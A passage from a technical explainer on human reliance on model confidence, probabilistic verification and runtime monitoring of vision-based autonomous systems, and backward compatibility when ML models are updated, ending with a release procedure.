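The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones for all three models. But nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, so the result doesn't show whether people would still heed "I am not sure" after months of seeing it. The researchers had also chosen questions to cover a wide range of confidence, and the models got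 only 50% to 63% of them right, so the gap could be a different size in everyday use.

Newer studies suggest that the problem remains. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) studied seven languages and found that, on multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by verbal hedges and then percentages stated by the model. People also interpreted hedges differently across languages, so a faithful translation of "fairly sure" may suggest a different probability than the original.

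In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect of stated confidence. They showed each of 5,151 US adults a single chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose. They added a sign of high or low confidence to some answers, regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The effect may have been weaker because Warren's participants saw only one answer, while Steyvers's judged many with different wordings and could compare them.

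### Appropriate reliance and joint accuracy

*Joint accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are right when a person and a model work together. A useful baseline is the accuracy of each alone. *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and rejecting its answer when it is wrong. To measure how advice changes decisions, researchers also need to know what the person would have decided without the advice. In the seven clinical studies that *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses, clinicians therefore gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final diagnosis.

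Someone who copies every answer is exactly as accurate as the model. But over-trust can still produce worse results than the same software running without a person, if the software would have handled the doubtful answers differently. The following example is invented.

A model reads 100 X-rays for fractures. It gives 80 answers with 95% confidence and 20 with 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, so 76 of the first group and 12 of the second are right. Without a doctor, the software accepts the 80 confident answers and orders a more detailed scan for the other 20. We assume the scan is always right. With a doctor in charge, the software displays each answer and its confidence. The doctor thinks 60% is good enough and orders scans for only five of the 20 doubtful cases. The model had three of those five right.

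| | Software alone | Doctor who over-trusts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Final results that are right | 96 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Model's right answers accepted | 76 of 88 | 85 of 88 |
| Model's wrong answers accepted | 4 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Scans ordered | 20 | 5 |

The doctor saves 15 scans, but six more patients get a wrong result. The model meets any calibration requirement. The mismatch is that its designers assumed a doctor would treat 60% as a reason to order a scan.

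People who reject good advice from a model can do worse than the model alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. Those who had been more confident beforehand were less likely to switch to the AI's conflicting answer.

### Two experiments with doctors

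In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five specialists.

Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The estimates became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

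Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, notices a shadow, and thinks disease is 80% likely. The AI also gives 80%. If the two opinions were independent, the combined odds would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the AI based its estimate on the same shadow, the probability should stay at 80%. Fusion software makes the same mistake when it treats two detectors that share their errors as independent.

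The study leaves open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant. The instructions presented the AI's scores as probabilities, so any miscalibration could also explain some of the harm.

*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) reports a better result. In the study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 colonoscopy videos, first without an AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. The AI alone scored 79.3% if its undecided cases count as errors, so the endoscopists with its help were only slightly more accurate than the AI.

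The AI displayed no percentage, but its diagnosis could change from one video frame to the next. The endoscopists took a steady diagnosis as a sign of confidence and a changing one as a sign of hesitation, and they were largely right. The AI was correct in 67% of the cases where they rated its confidence "very low" and 91% where they rated it "very high". When they had initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its diagnosis in 28% of the "very low" cases and 89% of the "very high" ones. The endoscopists' confidence in their own diagnoses was also a good guide to how accurate those diagnoses were. The session with AI always came second, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

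A person can improve on a model only by adding something, such as information the model lacks or a tendency to make different errors. Steyvers's participants had little to add. When they changed a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing a model's confidence helped people decide when to trust it but did not improve joint accuracy, probably because people struggled with the same cases as the model.

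Knowing things the AI does not isn't enough, though. The radiologists with clinical histories had such knowledge, and the AI's probabilities still did not help them on average. The endoscopists watched the same videos as the AI but could tell when its diagnosis was likely to be wrong. The experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that knowing where the model fails explains the different results.

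*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), which reanalysed the radiologists' data, provides some support for this explanation. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their own accuracy gained more from the AI, but the association was not statistically significant in several alternative analyses.

### Choosing what to show

Before showing users a model's confidence, a team should check that it predicts accuracy. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the model's confidence rose during a conversation but was not associated with correct diagnoses, so displaying it would have misled doctors.

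Training a model to state its confidence may help. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) did this with a small model. On one set of questions, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 50% fell from 84.8% to 13.3%. But the trained model answered only 28% of these questions correctly, so lowering its confidence on every answer would also have reduced this share.

Readers can misinterpret a confidence percentage if they don't know what it measures. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed mostly preferred percentages to labels, but they disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was right. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Wording such as "about 85 of 100 answers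 with this score were right" would rule out these misreadings. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), showing uncertainty made people slightly more accurate than showing predictions alone.

The software can express confidence in words by choosing a phrase based on the model's token probabilities, as in Steyvers's simulation, instead of letting the model choose its own. Small differences in wording matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...". A team should therefore test its phrases on the people who will read them, in each language.

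Showing a model's uncertainty in more detail isn't necessarily better. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people medical questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more, while showing uncertainty for each step of the reasoning made them check other sources less. Neither reliably improved their accuracy.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues for showing clinicians a suggestion only when the model is confident, because they have to verify every suggestion they see. Agarwal et al. support this with their finding that uncertain predictions did harm. They recommend giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. But people may misread a missing suggestion as a finding that nothing is wrong, so the display should state that the model has abstained.

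**Explanations** often make people more confident without making them more accurate, as happened to the clinicians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026). In the experiment where participants reached 49.8% with the AI's answers, they reached 48.8% when explanations were added. An explanation is more useful if it gives readers something they can check, such as the passage in the customer's email that mentions the damage.

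Teams can train people by showing them examples of the model's mistakes, or by letting them compare their own confidence with their results. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) took the second approach, and participants' final accuracy was higher than that of the AI alone. Examples alone may not be enough. Before their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues showed the radiologists 50 X-rays with the AI's predictions, but the radiologists still combined the evidence poorly.

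### Warnings on every answer

Many chatbots carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers anyway. The notice appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it may lower a reader's overall trust but can't help them find the errors. If 95 of 100 answers are right, a reader who checks each one will find nothing wrong 95 times and may well stop checking, much as nurses tire of clinical alerts that are usually false. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite research in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced over-trust, so a notice may still help new users.

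A selective warning gives people a better reason to keep checking. Suppose the software flags ten of the 100 answers, and these include three of the five errors. A reader who checks only the flagged answers finds an error in about every third answer instead of every twentieth. But two of the 90 unflagged answers, or about 2%, are still wrong, and the reader will probably assume that answers without a warning are safe. The specification therefore needs to limit the error rate among unflagged answers too.

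## Checking that the contract holds in use

Engineers can prove that a car is safe whenever its model's outputs satisfy a contract, but they can't prove that the outputs will satisfy it on ordinary roads. They can instead estimate from test data how often the model will cause an accident, monitor the outputs while the system runs, or correct doubtful outputs before the controller acts on them.

### From a confusion matrix to the chance of an accident

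A *confusion matrix* counts how often a model gives each answer for each true state. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used TaxiNet's matrices to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn too far. The matrix for the aircraft's heading follows.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
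|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left (2,101 images) | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right (1,972 images) | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each estimate. A second matrix gives the probabilities for position estimates. If the aircraft is on the centre line but pointing right, combining both matrices with the controller's rules gives a 57% chance that the next command straightens the aircraft and a 34% chance that the aircraft continues and drifts to the right. In the remaining 9% of cases, the controller turns it further right, past the heading limit.

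A *model checker*, a program that works through all possible sequences of events, repeats this calculation for every state and step. Checking thirty steps took less than 0.1 seconds, because the network's size doesn't affect the running time once a table has replaced it.

The table's counts also average over different conditions, so they don't show how errors depend on shadows or light. The calculation treats each estimate as independent, which gives a 2.8% chance that three estimates in a row wrongly show a straight aircraft pointing left. If a single shadow causes all three errors, the chance could be close to 30%. The calculation also assumes that the mix of images never changes, although TaxiNet is much less accurate in the dark.

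The zero in the table is a smaller problem. The model gives that error a probability of zero, but its absence from 2,101 images is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited data, but left out errors that never occurred in the data. They also couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours of computing.

### A guarantee that extends to a new environment

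Even with plenty of images, the probabilities may not apply at another airport. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a guarantee with three parts:

- With confidence 1 − *α*, the data behind the model describe the original environment correctly.
- If they do, at least 1 − *β* of runs in that environment are safe.
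- With probability 1 − *γ*, the model also fits a new environment, where the same limit on unsafe runs then applies.

The method gives each estimate a range of probabilities. For example, if 20 of 200 images taken in one place lead to a particular estimate, the 95% range is about 6% to 15%. The model checker finds the least safe combination of probabilities within these ranges, which determines *β*. To find *γ*, the team collects new data and calculates how likely the new error rates are to fall within the old ranges. Wider ranges make the model more likely to fit a new environment, but they reduce the guaranteed share of safe runs.

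In the first of two case studies, a simulated agent had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. With 95% confidence in the data, the method guaranteed success in at least 69% of runs from the far corner and at least 84% from a point near the target. Peper and colleagues then tested the agent in other environments, some of which added a constant error to the estimates.

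| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Probability that the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (4 tests) | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Constant error of 2.45 to 3 units (10 tests) | 51% down to 2.5% | 0% |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but these were easy cases. Peper and colleagues left out errors between 0 and 2.45 units because they couldn't establish whether those environments were outside the model. The results therefore don't show how well the method detects a moderate change.

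The probabilities in the last column also give less assurance than they appear to. The method calculates a separate probability for each small square of the area and reports the median, but the theorem covers only the most conservative way of combining them. If a run crosses ten squares and each has an independent 70% chance of fitting the model, the chance that all ten fit is only about 3%.

The second case study uses a camera to estimate the position of a car that has to climb out of a valley. The guarantee was 99.91% from both starting points that Peper and colleagues report. In both, the car was already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed, whereas the hard part of the task is rocking back and forth to gain that speed.

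### Testing only what nobody can prove

Engineers can often prove that a system is safe in favourable conditions, which leaves more time to test it in other conditions. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines simulated tests, computer-checked proofs, and assumptions such as a manufacturer's guarantee for a sensor.

In their first example, an emergency-braking system measures the distance to the car ahead with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser when the air is free of rain and snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera's reading is. A proof covers these cases, which make up 35% of the total, and simulations test the rest.

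| After 8 hours of testing | Tests alone | Tests, proofs and sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Braking system keeps its distance | At least 91.55% | At least 94.59% |
| Drone keeps to its corridor | At least 99.61% | At least 99.81% |

For the drone, the proof covers 53% of cases. Simulating only the other 47% allows about twice as many simulations of those cases in the same computing time, which explains why the upper limit on failures fell by half, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

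If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both hold with a probability of at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1. Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes slow the car as specified in at least 99% of cases, which lowers the overall bound by one percentage point. The formula is valid even if the failures are related. But the tool also multiplies the confidence levels of each piece of evidence, which requires the evidence to be independent. Two sensor guarantees based on the same faulty test track would not be independent.

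The guarantees apply only to the simulated systems. In the braking example, the simulated camera outputs the true distance plus random noise, so the example doesn't include the clustered errors of a real network. A team could replace the noise with recorded errors, but it would still have to show that those errors are representative of the ones that would occur on the roads where the car will drive.

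### What a monitor can check

Păsăreanu and colleagues built a monitor from the version of the weakest assumption that refers only to TaxiNet's estimates, because the aircraft's true position is unknown during operation.

In the simplest model, the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and each command has exactly one possible result. The monitor can therefore work out the aircraft's position from the commands. If an estimate leads to a right turn, the aircraft must now be on the right and pointing right, where only a left turn is safe. The monitor raises an alarm if the next estimate would lead to any other command. Its seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the model aircraft can reach.

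The monitor is therefore only as good as the model of the aircraft's movement. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface would gradually introduce errors into the position calculated from commands, which is why the aircraft needs a camera.

An alarm aborts the run, so the aircraft is unlikely to complete a long taxi. With a 1% chance of an alarm at each step, for example, it would have a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and a 5% chance of completing 300. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop safely, but a car on a motorway may not be able to, so its designers have to decide what it should do after an alarm.

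Another kind of monitor checks activity inside the network. In the study that used confusion matrices, Păsăreanu and colleagues found patterns of neuron activity that tended to accompany large errors. Their monitor rejected images that produced these patterns and passed the other 82%. The heading was correct for 76% of the images that passed, compared with 70% of all images. However, the monitor rejected only about a third of the images with wrong headings, and 42% of the images it rejected had correct ones.

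After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. If each image had an independent 18% chance of rejection, this would happen about once in 30 million attempts. But the aircraft barely moves between images, so the same problem may cause all ten rejections.

A monitor in a simulator can use the true state. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta wrote contracts for InterFuser, an existing AI driver, and monitored them in the CARLA driving simulator. The perception contract allows another car's estimated position to be off by up to 2 metres along the road, but its lane must be correct. The control contract requires braking when the estimated gap, less those 2 metres, is at most the braking distance plus a margin. They also used software to check that the contracts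 for the parts together rule out a crash with a car ahead. When a failure occurs, the combination of violated contracts helps to find its cause.

| What the monitor finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Perception contract violated, no crash | A fault that did no harm this time, or a contract that is too strict |
| Perception contract violated, crash | Perception contributed to the crash |
| Environment contract violated | Another driver did something the contract excludes, or the contract is unrealistic |
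| Crash, but no other contract violated | A mistake in the contracts or the simulation setup |

With this method, Goyal and colleagues located the faults behind crashes and found component failures that could have caused a crash but didn't. They also found crashes that the car could have avoided by acting in time. They had to revise the contracts several times, because a contract that is too strict fails in simulation and one that is too weak doesn't rule out a crash.

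A real car can do some of this checking afterwards from its recordings. Once the hypothetical car's tracker has followed a pedestrian to within a few metres, software can count how often the detector missed that person in the five images taken between 29 and 23 metres away. The team could use these counts to estimate the rate in the detector's contract, but the estimate would be too low because a pedestrian whom the detector never finds leaves no track to check.

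### Correcting an estimate before the controller uses it

Miao and colleagues' correction method uses a perception contract in reverse, starting from an estimate and finding the true states that could have produced it. In fog, for example, an estimate of 30 metres to the car ahead might mean a true distance of anywhere from 18 to 33 metres. The controller then acts as though the distance were 18 metres.

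The researchers trained a second network on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. This network samples its weights at random on each run, so running it repeatedly on one estimate produces a set of possible states. The system then picks the riskiest of these states using a formula based on the distance to the car ahead, the distance from the lane's centre and the heading.

The safety proof requires the set to contain the true state every time, but on test data it did so 91.2% of the time. Such gaps may explain why 12 of the 45 unsafe scenarios stayed unsafe, but the choice of steering method also seems to matter. Three steering methods each faced the same 15 combinations of road and bad weather. Even with correction, one failed in nine, another in three and the third in none. The third may have tolerated errors that the learned sets didn't cover, or kept the car out of situations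 where such errors occur.

The method also needs states that can be ordered by risk, so that any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Following another car largely meets this requirement, because slowing down for a car that is further away than expected does little harm. The hypothetical braking rule doesn't, because needless hard braking is dangerous too. Neither "pedestrian" nor "no pedestrian" is the safe guess, so the rule still needs a calibrated probability.

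### Whether the mismatch disappears or moves

One objection is that researchers have written these contracts only for very small problems. Peper and colleagues divided each of two coordinates into 24 parts, which gave 576 squares. Dividing four coordinates the same way would give about 330,000 regions, and six would give about 190 million. Describing a street with ten road users takes at least 40 coordinates, because each user has a position and a velocity in two directions.

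Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping estimates that lead to similar decisions, which works well for a taxiing controller with only three commands. A car's designers could write the contract about only the nearest pedestrian in the car's path. The proof would then assume that some other program always selects the right pedestrian. A mismatch could occur in that program instead, but its programmers can read and test its code, which is easier than specifying a network.

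Another objection is that cautious limits can make a system unusable. In the target-reaching study, the method guaranteed 69% success for an agent that succeeded in every unshifted test run. A monitor with similarly cautious limits would keep stopping a system that was working. Miao and colleagues' correction hardly slowed the car, so caution can have little effect on performance, at least in simulated car-following. The greater danger is how people respond to interruptions. Uber delayed its car's emergency braking by a second because of worries about false alarms. If a team loosens a monitor until the alarms stop, the monitor no longer enforces the assumption that the proof depends on, and the mismatch returns. Making the model more accurate or the controller more tolerant reduces the alarms without weakening the monitor.

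Two teams may still use the same word differently, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that an interface specification define the object classes, coordinates, units and period of validity, the meaning of any confidence value, and what the component reports when it doesn't recognise something. Writing these definitions exposes mismatches, such as whether "pedestrian" includes a woman pushing a bicycle. Someone still has to check that the network applies the definitions, since the paper says that such specifications document assumptions and are not guarantees on their own.

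A more radical answer is to remove the interface by training a single network to go from camera images directly to steering and braking. There is then no detector score for a braking rule to misinterpret, so that mismatch disappears. *End-to-end training* can also adapt the braking to the errors the network makes. The team can stage encounters with dummy pedestrians and count collisions without first working out an acceptable miss rate.

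Other mismatches remain because the car and its supervising driver still depend on the network's output. The network may have learned to brake in a car that stops faster than the one it now drives. The driver still assumes that the network works in fog. If it fails to brake for a pedestrian, the team can't easily tell whether it missed the pedestrian or misjudged the distance, because it has no equivalent of InterFuser's separate perception output. Any change to the network also calls all the earlier tests into question, which Vin and colleagues point out is a drawback of any system tested as a single unit.

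Developers can train the network end to end and still have it output a list of detected objects for monitors and investigators. But a monitor that uses this list relies on the network braking and steering according to the same objects. Unless someone specifies and tests this, the network could list a pedestrian correctly yet not brake or steer to avoid them.

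## Releasing a new version without breaking its consumers

After a network is retrained, its earlier test results may no longer apply, even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose the online shop's language model correctly identifies the reason for a complaint in 90 of every 100 emails, and all its errors are in emails that mention more than one order. The shop knows this and has an employee handle those emails, so it sends no wrong refunds.

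The shop then installs a version that reads 93 of every 100 emails correctly. It corrects seven of the ten old errors but misreads four emails that the old version got right, each about a single order. No rule sends those four to the employee, so the refund software acts on them. The model's error rate has fallen from 10% to 7%, but the share of emails that lead to a wrong decision has risen from 0% to 4%.

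Each of the four emails is a *negative flip*, a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. When accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, there could be anywhere from zero to seven negative flips per 100 emails, so the two accuracy figures alone aren't enough to work out the number.

A new version can also break a consumer without any flips. Suppose the hypothetical car's detector has calibrated scores and the car brakes hard at 0.85. A new version ranks its reports in the same order, so its average precision is unchanged and it still passes its test. But its logits are half as large, so a report that used to score 0.95 now scores 0.81, and the car slows gently for a pedestrian it would have braked hard for. The 0.85 threshold is now equivalent to 0.97 on the old scale. The team could lower the threshold to 0.70, or double the logits, which would also restore the old scale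 for every other consumer of the score.

### From people's habits to compatible training

Research on this problem began with updates to models that people had already learned when to trust. Bansal and colleagues studied these updates in 2019, and *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a closely related experiment in which workers labelled objects as defective or not with advice from an AI called Marvin. Marvin was initially right 80% of the time. Workers could accept its advice or pay to compute the correct answer, so they scored well only by learning where Marvin went wrong. The teams did worse after an update that made Marvin more accurate but added errors in new places, and better after compatible updates.

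*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava et al., 2020) studies the problem in machine-learning systems more generally. It measures compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. For the shop, this is 86 of 90, or 95.6%.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to train image classifiers that aims to prevent negative flips. The method builds on *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Plain distillation would also copy the old model's mistakes, so the method gives more weight to images the old model classified correctly. Training the new model to imitate a group of networks reduced flips further without affecting accuracy.

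*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measures the flips that occur in language models when developers replace a base model and retrain the small add-on that adapts it to a task. Its remedy is to train the add-on further, to imitate the new model where the add-on predicts the next token correctly and the old model where it doesn't. The table shows the results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding.

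| Update | Accuracy, old → new | Negative flips | Accuracy with MUSCLE | Flips with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 79.5% | 6.1% |
| Vicuna 1.3 → 1.5 | 72.2% → 71.5% | 10.5% | 78.1% | 6.4% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2 | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | 77.9% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1 → 1.5 | 32.4% → 69.8% | 2.5% | 69.9% | 2.3% |

The Llama update left accuracy almost unchanged, but the answers to one question in ten changed from right to wrong, and about as many changed from wrong to right. A team that saw the two accuracy figures might have skipped further tests because the update looked small.

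MUSCLE cut the Llama flips by 41%. Some of that reduction came from better accuracy, since total errors also fell by 24%. The method did little for the Phi updates, where the new model was much better than the old one. On school mathematics problems, it reduced Phi 1.5's accuracy from 30% to 27% by making the model imitate a predecessor that got only 3% right.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where both versions are wrong in different ways, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistake. Likewise, if the shop's code corrects a wrong label that the old model often gave, it won't correct a different wrong label from the new one.

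Most methods of this kind need the old model's weights. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) notes that companies increasingly keep these secret and that training large models is expensive. The paper is about search systems, which store each document as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar documents close together. If a new model's embeddings aren't comparable with the stored ones, the operator must recompute the whole collection. Even then, individual searches can get worse while the average improves. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures these losses when an independently trained search model replaces an existing one.

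### Sending doubtful cases back to the old version

A team that can't prevent flips could keep the old model running for the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether anyone can identify those requests in advance. They studied five updates to open-weight models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On a set of programming problems, each old model had solved between 43 and 125, and its replacement failed 10 to 17 of those, which was at least 8% in every case.

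Two possible predictors of flips are the new model's confidence and how differently the two versions rate the same answer. In tests, confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the versions helped more often with code. No signal was best for every update.

A deployed system also has no record of which of the old model's answers were right. When Sheng and Lu removed that information, confidence predicted flips much less well. On one multiple-choice test, the chance that it ranked a flip as riskier than a case that didn't flip fell from 82–85% to 59–63%, where guessing would give 50%.

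They then sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. In the best of the three cases they discuss, this repaired five of 17 flips, for a net gain of three problems in 164. They chose the signal after seeing the results, and comparing versions requires running both models on every request. For most consumers, testing the new version before its release is probably a better use of the money.

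### Changes behind an unchanged name

A supplier can also change a model's behaviour without announcing a new version. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

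*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the dates of two faults that affected Claude models. The first affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), later added Opus 3 to the affected models. The first, a routing fault, reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

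A shop that had specified Sonnet 4 by name would still have received the faulty output. It could have looked for the fault by sending the same 200 emails every night and comparing the answers with saved ones. But a fault that affects 1% of requests would affect only about two of the 200 emails, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs of one version. At 16%, it would affect about 32.

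The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each request) and the software around an agent can also change while the name stays the same. Sheng and Lu point out that either change can cause regressions similar to those from infrastructure changes.

### A better model that guesses more often

Some updates raise a model's overall scores but weaken a property that a consumer relies on. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, compares Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with Gemini 4 Argon, which was released four weeks earlier. The company combines nine tests into an overall index. One of them, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The test's *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

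| | Argon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 50 | 59 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 48% | 58% |
| Hallucination rate | 4% | 11% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions (calculated) | 2 | 5 |

The settings seem comparable. Carbon ran with high reasoning. The article doesn't state Argon's setting for this test, but it gives "high" for Argon elsewhere, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes as the highest available. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says all models face identical conditions. Each model answered the 3,000 questions only once, but the difference between roughly 60 and 140 wrong answers is too large to be chance. An earlier figure of 15% for Argon apparently comes from the previous version of the test, so it can't be compared with either rate.

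Suppose the shop's help page displays every answer the model gives and passes a question to an employee when the model declines. If we ignore partly correct answers, the share of displayed answers that are wrong rises from about 4% to 7%. For every 100 questions, Carbon gives about ten more right answers and 2.5 more wrong ones, so upgrading is better unless a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. The shop can't decide this from the overall index, which gives avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%, so Carbon's higher hallucination rate lowers its score by only about a third of a point.

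*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), by contrast, keeps the existing model's answers and adds only the option of withholding them. The consumer can lose right answers but never receives a new wrong one, and the developers set the threshold for withholding by measuring how many right answers are lost. This update is relatively safe if the consumer can already handle a missing answer.

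### A release procedure

A team that depends on someone else's model can follow the steps below in order. None of them requires access to the model's weights.

| Step | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the version | Improvements have to wait, and the supplier may retire the old version | Faults and changes in the software that runs the model |
| Keep a test set for each consumer | Someone must label the cases and update them when the consumer changes | Consumers that nobody has listed |
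| Count negative flips, weighted by harm | Someone must judge the cases where the versions disagree | Harmful flips too rare to appear in the set |
| Recheck calibration and thresholds | Fresh labelled cases with scores near each threshold | Conditions that the labelled cases don't include |
| Run old and new side by side, using only the old output | Up to twice the computing | How people and traffic would react to the new output |
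| Release in stages | Weeks of delay, with two versions to support | Rare failures, while few cases use the new version |
| Keep a way back | The old version must stay ready to run | Data that the new version has already changed |

Only cases where the two versions disagree can be flips, so only those need labelling. In the shop's example, the versions disagree on 11 to 14 of every 100 emails, so the shop could run both on 10,000 stored emails and have someone check at most 1,400. It should also run the old version twice to find out how many answers change without an update. Sheng and Lu cite Cacioli, who argues that repeated sampling measures changes between versions more reliably than a single answer from each.

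The flip rate has more than one definition. Yan and colleagues divide the number of flips by all cases, which gives 4% for the shop, while Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 4.4%. The difference is larger when the old model was poor. In the HellaSwag table, Phi 1's flips are 2.5% of all questions but 7.6% of the questions it had answered correctly.

An update that reduces the number of errors can still be worse when errors are weighted by harm. The shop's new version corrects seven emails, but this brings no immediate benefit because the employee handles those emails anyway. If each of the four new errors leads to a wrong refund of £40, the update costs the shop £160 for every 100 emails. The shop could remove the old rule to save the employee's time, but the three remaining old errors would then get through as well.

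Small hospitals often lack enough local cases for the threshold check. Running the versions side by side uses the same idea as the silent sepsis trial at Mass General Brigham. For the car, a side-by-side run could show that the new detector would have triggered hard braking, but not whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

Each stage of a release must last long enough to reveal the failures the team is worried about. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a day and gives 1% of them to the new version. The stage would have to last about 30 days for a fault that affects one email in 1,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A supplier may replace the model sooner than that, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. The first users may also be unrepresentative. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen,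 2026) reports that Google first gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders, to gather feedback before a wider release. An online shop would learn little about refunds from their experience.

Rolling back to an old version can also cause a mismatch. Suppose the car's team lowers the braking threshold to 0.70 for the new detector, then finds a fault and restores the old detector but not its threshold. The car now brakes hard when the old detector's score reaches 0.70, although it should do so only at 0.85. The team should store each model version with its thresholds and calibration, and release or withdraw them together.

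### What regulators require

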